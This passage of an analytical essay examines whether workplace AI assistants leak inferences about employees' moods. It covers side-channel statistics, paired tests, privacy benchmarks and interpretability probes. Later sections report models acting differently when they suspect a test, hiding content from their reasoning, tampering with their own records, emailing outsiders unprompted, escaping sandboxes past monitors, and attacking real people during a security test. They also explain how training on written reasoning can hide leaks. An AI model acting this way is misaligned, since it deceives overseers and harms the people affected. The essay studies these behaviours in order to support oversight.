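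Not telling the manager may disadvantage her, since a kind manager who knew she was upset might have offered her the whole week off. With one extra question, the assistant can find out whether she would like the manager to know that things are difficult at home. She may be relieved not to have to raise it herself.

An employer could instruct an assistant, "Tell us if anyone mentions a union." The assistant could follow this instruction without inferring anything, because it only has to look for a word. It would flag an employee who asked about her credit union. A rule that covered only the model's own conclusions would allow such flags and leave the employer to draw the conclusion. The draft rule prohibits them because the recipient could learn about someone's political leaning from the flag alone.

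The employer may have a respectable motive, such as wanting staff to get correct answers about their collective agreement. It can do that by giving the assistant the agreement. In a large firm, it could also ask for a count of such questions. American labour law generally forbids companies to spy on union activity, so the instruction may also be illegal. The assistant can apply the rule without settling that legal question.

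### What a priority tag gives away

Suppose the employer drops its mood tags and instead tells the assistant to mark a ticket urgent if a deadline is near or if the employee seems distressed. The tickets don't mention anyone's feelings. In a hypothetical month, the assistant opens 1,000 tickets, 50 of them for distressed employees. A deadline is near for 4% of those 50 tickets and 4% of the rest.

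| When the assistant marks a ticket urgent | Urgent tickets from the 50 distressed employees | Urgent tickets from the other 950 | Chance that an urgent ticket is from a distressed employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline is near or the employee seems distressed | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| A deadline is near | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Under the first instruction, a manager who sees an "urgent" tag can raise the estimated chance that the employee is distressed from 5% to 51%. The manager can also assume that nearly everyone without a tag is fine, because only 10 of the 922 untagged tickets come from distressed employees.

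The problem gets worse if the ticket also shows the deadline. When a ticket is urgent and no deadline is near, distress is the only remaining explanation, so the manager knows what the assistant concluded even though the assistant never stated it.

Under the second instruction, the chance stays at 5%, so the tag reveals nothing new. This suggests a precise test for side channels. A tag is safe if it tells the recipient nothing about the protected state beyond what the recipient may already know from the request:

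P(distressed | tag, request) = P(distressed | request)

An assistant can roughly apply the test by asking whether someone who had read only the request would choose the same tag. If not, the difference must come from something the recipient isn't meant to learn. An employee can still ask for her ticket to be marked urgent, and the tag then passes on her own wish.

Other outputs can reveal an inference in the same way. The assistant might send employees who seem distressed to a wellbeing queue, or write longer summaries about them. A link to the counselling service can expose someone if the assistant offers it only to people who seem low and the employer can see who clicked. The model's reasoning could also reveal an inference. OpenAI hides this reasoning from developers but may show them a summary, and a summary that included "considered that the user may be depressed" would be a report.

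Closing every side channel would make the assistant worse at its job, because if it had to treat everybody identically, it couldn't suggest counselling to the employee who needs it most. It is better to let the assistant adapt what it tells the user while standardising what the operator receives. For instance, the employer could use a counselling link that records no names.

### Fixed rules and the model's judgement

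Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good values and trust its judgement, and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. It accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to test and harder to manipulate. But it worries that a model trained on a rule that sometimes serves people badly will also learn something unwanted from it. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

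The non-disclosure rule carries a similar risk, because a model that has learned never to mention a user's distress to anybody might also become colder towards the user. Training examples should therefore show it responding warmly to the employee and leaving her mood out of the ticket. They should also include hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when a decision is difficult. The case of the shaky voice on the telephone would teach a model more than a request to send the police a user's voting record, which it should obviously refuse.

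Some cases will turn out badly under a fixed rule. An employee might ask over several evenings about emergency loans and short-term housing, mention that her husband checks her phone, and then stop replying mid-sentence. She has never said that she is in danger. A thoughtful colleague might call someone, but the rule doesn't allow the assistant to, because she has stated neither a plan nor an act. If her husband is violent, following the rule could lead to serious harm. Calling could also harm her if he answered the door, or if she had only lost her signal. While she is still writing, the assistant can ask whether she is safe and tell her how to reach a helpline without leaving a trace on her phone.

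Leaving the decision to the model would help in a case like hers only if it judged well, and its judgement would rest on a kind of inference that is often wrong. The operator could also influence that judgement, since it writes the system prompt. An employer that explains at length that it reads wellbeing tickets only to support people may persuade a model that would have resisted a blunt order. The user sees none of this. She can read a six-point rule and decide what to tell the assistant, but she can't predict a model's judgement about a conversation she hasn't had yet.

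Even under the fixed rule, the assistant needs judgement to tell a threat from a short story and to work out how an HR officer would interpret a phrase. The rule fixes who may receive an inference and on what evidence, because operators have the most to gain from bending those terms and users most need to know them in advance. Publishing the rule would not guarantee that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and that only using the models can show how closely they follow it.

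## Checking that an assistant keeps the rule

Even users who have read the rule can't tell whether the assistant follows it, because they normally don't see the tickets. A single ticket may also show little to someone who does see it. An "urgent" tag, for example, reveals distress only if the assistant puts it on distressed employees' tickets more often than on other people's, so a tester has to compare many tickets.

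### The paired test

The tester writes two versions of a conversation that end in the same request, such as a request to swap Thursday's shift. In one version, the employee first asks whether the health plan covers counselling and whether a doctor's note has to name the illness. In the other, she first asks equally long questions about parking and public holidays. The assistant handles both, and the tester collects everything it sends to the operator, including the ticket, its priority, its queue and its length. A classifier, which could be a language model or an experienced HR officer, then looks at one output at a time and labels it as coming from the distressed employee or not.

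The classifier must not see the conversation, because the questions in it would reveal the answer. If the operator also receives transcripts, the test measures only what the assistant adds to them.

The result is the classifier's advantage, the difference between how often it answers "yes" for the two groups:

advantage = P(yes | distressed) − P(yes | calm)

An advantage of 0 means that the outputs didn't help the classifier, and an advantage of 1 means that they let it identify every case correctly. Cryptographers use the same measure for how well an attacker can tell two encrypted messages apart. In the earlier priority-tag example, the assistant marked 80% of distressed employees' tickets as urgent and 4% of the others. A classifier that answered "yes" only for urgent tickets would have an advantage of 0.76. When only deadlines counted, both rates were 4%, so the advantage would be 0.

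Most leaks will be less obvious. Suppose the tester runs 400 pairs, which gives 800 outputs, and the classifier answers "yes" for 240 of the 400 distressed users and 192 of the 400 calm ones. Its advantage is 60% minus 48%, or 0.12. It is right 448 times out of 800, or 56% of the time. When the groups are the same size, one figure follows from the other:

accuracy = 1/2 + advantage/2

If the classifier guessed at random over 800 trials, its accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or about 1.8 percentage points. The observed accuracy of 56% is 6 points above chance, which is about 3.4 standard errors. Guessing would do this well roughly once in 3,000 such tests, so the assistant is almost certainly leaking something. The tester can look for the source by removing the tags, then the free text, and running the classifier again each time.

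This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester used only ten different requests, 40 times each, an oddity in one of them would affect 80 outputs, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

A result close to 50% is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be bad at detecting leaks. The tester can check this by instructing the assistant to hint at the user's mood and seeing whether the classifier detects the hints. Small leaks also take far more trials to find. An advantage of 0.02 is a sixth of 0.12, so detecting it as clearly takes 36 times as many trials, or about 29,000.

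The tester should also check that the tickets are still useful, because an assistant that sent HR a blank ticket for everyone would have an advantage of zero.

### What a clean result leaves open

The advantage does not reliably reveal rare but blatant leaks. An assistant that wrote "seems depressed" in one of every thousand tickets from distressed employees, and otherwise revealed nothing about users' mental states, would have an advantage of about 0.001. Few testers could run enough trials to detect that. They can instead search the tickets for explicit statements about the user's state of mind.

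If testers find no leaks in 3,000 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.1%, because an assistant with that rate would get through 3,000 trials without a leak about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, ten million similar conversations would produce about 10,000 leaks. As a rule of thumb, if testers see no leaks in n trials, the rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a leak.

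Automated testing could reach that number, but only for the kinds of conversation the tester thought to include. A rate measured on requests to swap shifts is weak evidence of what happens when somebody asks for bereavement leave in broken English.

### Tests of privacy norms

Researchers have been testing for several years whether models share personal information appropriately. In ConfAIde, an early benchmark based on contextual integrity, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. *PrivacyLens* (2024) tests models that can use tools such as a calendar or email. The model receives a record of the steps an assistant has taken so far and has to complete the task, for example by writing a message. In one case, the message mentions a lunch with a recruiter, and a manager who read it could easily infer an intention to resign.

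Later benchmarks give the model much more information to withhold. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used 10 fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each, about matters such as health, money and relationships. The tested model had all of a person's details in its memory and wrote messages for about 45 tasks, such as asking a financial adviser for help with investments. A detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 labelled the details for each task while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

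GPT-5 leaked more as it did more tasks, wrongly revealing 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different runs. If the chance of a leak is p each time, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If an assistant had a 2% chance of revealing an employee's low mood in each ticket, it would have a 55% chance of revealing it at least once in 40 tickets.

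Telling the models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem. They tended to share everything or nothing, when the task required them to choose what to share. Adding only a non-disclosure rule to the system prompt may therefore lead an assistant to withhold necessary details too, such as the dates in a leave request.

GPT-5 supplied the labels for CIMemories and was also one of the models tested, which may have favoured GPT-5. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the published data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

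The models in that study are now old, but much newer ones also leak. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks across 11 kinds of application, including email, Slack and calendars. An agent here is a model together with the software that lets it act. None of the tasks asked for private information, but some asked for something like a self-contained briefing, which may lead an agent to include whatever it has found. In one task, an HR employee wanted to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and an agent built on GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive record from the candidate's background check.

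| Test | Setting | Measure | Range across models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories (2025) | Messages written from stored memories | Details wrongly revealed at least once in five runs | 15% (GPT-4o) to 69% (Qwen-3 32B) |
| *CI-Work* (2026) | Tasks inside a company | Violation rate | 16% (DeepSeek-R1) to 51% (Grok-3) |
| AgentCIScope (2026) | Tasks across several applications | Tasks with at least one leak in a single run | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK) |

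The three tests count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. The AgentCIScope rates are also much higher than an ordinary office should expect, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The rates are more useful for comparing agents. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so incompetence doesn't explain why the leakiest ones leaked. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with one set of surrounding software and 43.6% with another, so a provider's test of the model alone may not apply to the product an employer installs.

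Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of social security numbers, but 85% of personal preferences. They were relatively careful with medical records. An inference about someone's mood has no recognisable format, so it may be closer to a preference than to a card number.

Fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own examples, can undo good behaviour. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), this can happen even when the examples are harmless. An employer should therefore retest its assistant after fine-tuning it on old HR tickets.

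These benchmarks mostly concern written facts, whereas the non-disclosure rule concerns conclusions the model has drawn. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) comes closer with a benchmark for private information that emerges only across several sessions. Some tests also use definitions of a leak that don't suit the rule. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that AgentDAM, a test of web agents, counts any use of sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. An assistant would fail by that standard if it spoke more gently to a sad employee.

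Most of these tests also check only what the assistant chooses to send, but a manager can ask a follow-up question. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between two agents and studies how the number of turns affects leakage. A paired test could also include more turns by having the recipient ask, "Did she sound all right?"

### Contacting outsiders without being asked

An assistant can also report on its own initiative. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes done this in tests where someone appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which gives a model evidence of a company's wrongdoing and a way to send email, and records whether it contacts the authorities or the press. The programmer Simon Willison tried a version of this test on several models and concluded that "they pretty much all will"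 report wrongdoing, according to *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*. In July, Browne claimed that xAI's Grok 4 always did so, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*.

These results show that the behaviour wasn't limited to Anthropic's models, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, since the tests supply strong evidence of a crime and an obvious way to report it. The models are also more than a year old. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a more recent set of case studies, includes models that coached whistleblowers. A test that counted only the model's own emails would miss information that got out this way.

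SnitchBench also doesn't count emails to addresses inside the company, which are the messages that matter most to an employee. An assistant that wrote to her manager about her mood would therefore pass.

A better test would give an HR assistant an email tool and no instructions about reporting. Some simulated users would seem low, some would be furious with a manager, and some would state a plan to hurt him. The tester would count every message the assistant sent to anyone other than the user. Under the draft rule, the assistant should send none for the first two groups, while for the third it could alert only the emergency contact.

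### Reading the model's internal states

An assistant can pass a paired test because it withheld what it inferred or because it never inferred that anything was wrong. An assistant that fails to detect distress today may detect it after the next upgrade and start disclosing it. Researchers can sometimes distinguish the two cases by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a conversation. They look for a user model, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user.

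In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for a representation of the user inside Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. They generated thousands of conversations with fictional users of specified age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the model's internal numbers at that point. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of those numbers, to identify the user's category. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations left out of training.

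The researchers could also change the model's assumptions about the user. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal numbers towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. They also built a dashboard that let users see and correct the model's assumptions, and tried it with 19 people, who appreciated the added control.

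High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well the text alone predicts the same thing. Garg calls this the floor, calls the best score achievable from all the available information the ceiling, and measures how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

share of the gap = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

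If the floor is 0.90, the ceiling 1.00 and the probe scores 0.92, the probe has covered only a fifth of the gap. Garg re-examined four well-known studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their results. This criticism doesn't apply to the flight experiment, because when the researchers changed the internal numbers, the answer changed too.

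Later methods work on more natural conversations. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that reveal a model's beliefs about a user better than asking the model does. One of their concerns is that a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's fears.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed three small open models' inferences about a user into 128 numbers that the researchers could read and edit. Editing the user's apparent intent changed whether a model refused the same request. Probes trained on users who stated their characteristics outright worked almost perfectly on similar text, but scored only about 0.4 out of 1 on natural conversations. A probe trained on messages like "I'm depressed" could similarly miss what a model infers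 from questions about sick days.

A tester could make the paired test cleaner by keeping the conversation the same, editing only the model's belief that the user is distressed, and seeing whether the ticket changes. This kind of editing isn't precise enough yet. In Holmov and colleagues' best case, an edit changed the intended belief 78% of the time but also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

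An inference that stays inside the model isn't a report, because nobody has received it. A provider shouldn't be penalised because a probe detected "distressed", since the assistant may need that inference to answer kindly. But a probe's reading becomes a report as soon as anyone except the user sees it. Chen and colleagues' dashboard is harmless when only the employee sees it, but it would be a surveillance tool if her manager could see it too. Testers should therefore use simulated users or volunteers when they look inside a model. They also need access to its internals, which for commercial models usually requires the provider's help.

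### When the model suspects a test

Current models often suspect they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

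There is some evidence that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

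Anthropic's figures don't show how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high for test awareness that influenced one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

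A model that suspects a privacy test might leave everyone's mood out of the tickets, then go back to hinting at it in real use. A leak during a test is therefore stronger evidence that the model breaks the non-disclosure rule than the absence of a leak is that it follows the rule. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation wasn't real. Their advice follows an incident in which a model attacked real people during a security test, apparently believing they were simulated.

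Testers can reduce the problem by running the paired test inside the operator's software, using requests donated by volunteers. They can also compare the test results with live tickets. If in testing the assistant never marks a ticket urgent unless it has a deadline, but it marks 5% of real tickets urgent without one, testers can tell that the assistant behaves differently with real tickets, and they don't need to learn how any employee feels.

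### Training on what the model writes

A provider that finds a leak will want to train the model to stop it, and the easiest target is the model's written reasoning. If the model writes "this user seems depressed" in its reasoning before marking a ticket urgent, the provider could penalise that sentence.

Penalizing the assistant for writing that the user seems depressed could easily backfire, because the penalty wouldn't apply to the urgent tag on her ticket. The assistant might stop writing the inference but still mark the ticket urgent, which would make the leak harder to find. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, but a ticket about sick leave needs far less reasoning than that.

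Models also depend less on written reasoning than they used to. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the earlier models AISI had tested. Deciding that somebody sounds low is surely easier than that, so reasoning that doesn't mention a user's mood is very little evidence that the model didn't infer it. The report concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

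The provider can instead train on what reaches the operator, for example by rewarding tickets from which a classifier can't predict the user's mood. This carries a smaller version of the same risk, because the model may learn to fool that classifier. The provider should use a different classifier for the final test and never train against it.

### Logs, instructions, audits and hardware

The simplest check that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test is a log of tool calls, which records what the assistant sent, to whom and when. Software outside the model should write the log and store it where the assistant can't change it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records.

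Companies can search very large logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but mistakenly left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious. Because a search misses any incidents in transcripts it doesn't cover, an operator would need to show that its log is complete.

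Hints such as "please handle gently" are hard to spot even in a complete log, and monitors that check only actions can miss much more serious behavior. In AISI's least secure simulated test environment, Mythos 5.2 broke out without setting off such a monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. A log of tickets also contains sensitive information, so few people should have access to it.

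Operators could publish the assistant's system prompt so that employees or their union can see whether it tells the assistant to file wellbeing tickets. An employer whose prompt contains confidential business information could publish only the part about what the assistant passes on. Readers would still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

An independent auditor could compare the two, given enough access and the freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the research organisation METR, wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's own report. Anthropic could also have blocked publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions, but when a company can block reviews, a reader of a favourable one can't know how many unfavourable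 ones it has stopped. The reviewers expect different terms in future. An auditor of the non-disclosure rule would need the system prompt, the logs, a record of who had opened the transcripts, and the right to publish.

Confidential computing can replace some of this trust with a technical guarantee. A special processor runs the assistant in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Before sending a message, the user's device can compare that fingerprint with a published one and refuse to send the message if they differ. If the fingerprint covers the system prompt and the filter on outgoing messages, the operator can't secretly swap either. The guarantee depends on the chip maker being trustworthy and the hardware having no serious flaws. It also proves only which software is running, so somebody still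 has to test whether that software leaks.

Each check covers only some of the four routes by which an inference can leave a conversation.

| Check | Operator's instructions | Assistant's own initiative | Provider's monitoring | Second model reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Yes | Yes, unless it is rare | No | No |
| Test with an email tool | Yes, if the tester includes the instructions | Yes | No | No |
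| Reading internal states | Can help explain a leak | Can help explain a leak | No | No |
| Log of tool calls | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Published instructions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes | Yes | Only with access to the provider's records | Only with access to records of who used the transcripts |
| Confidential computing | Proves which instructions are running | Proves that a filter is running | Can prevent it | Can prevent it |

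Testing the assistant can't reveal what happens on the last two routes, because the assistant takes no part in them. An auditor can look for a second model, but an employer that copied its transcripts to another system before the audit might escape notice. Confidential computing can prevent this only if the operator never receives a readable transcript. Many employers will want to keep one in case of a complaint or lawsuit, and they would have to rely on access records and short deletion periods instead.
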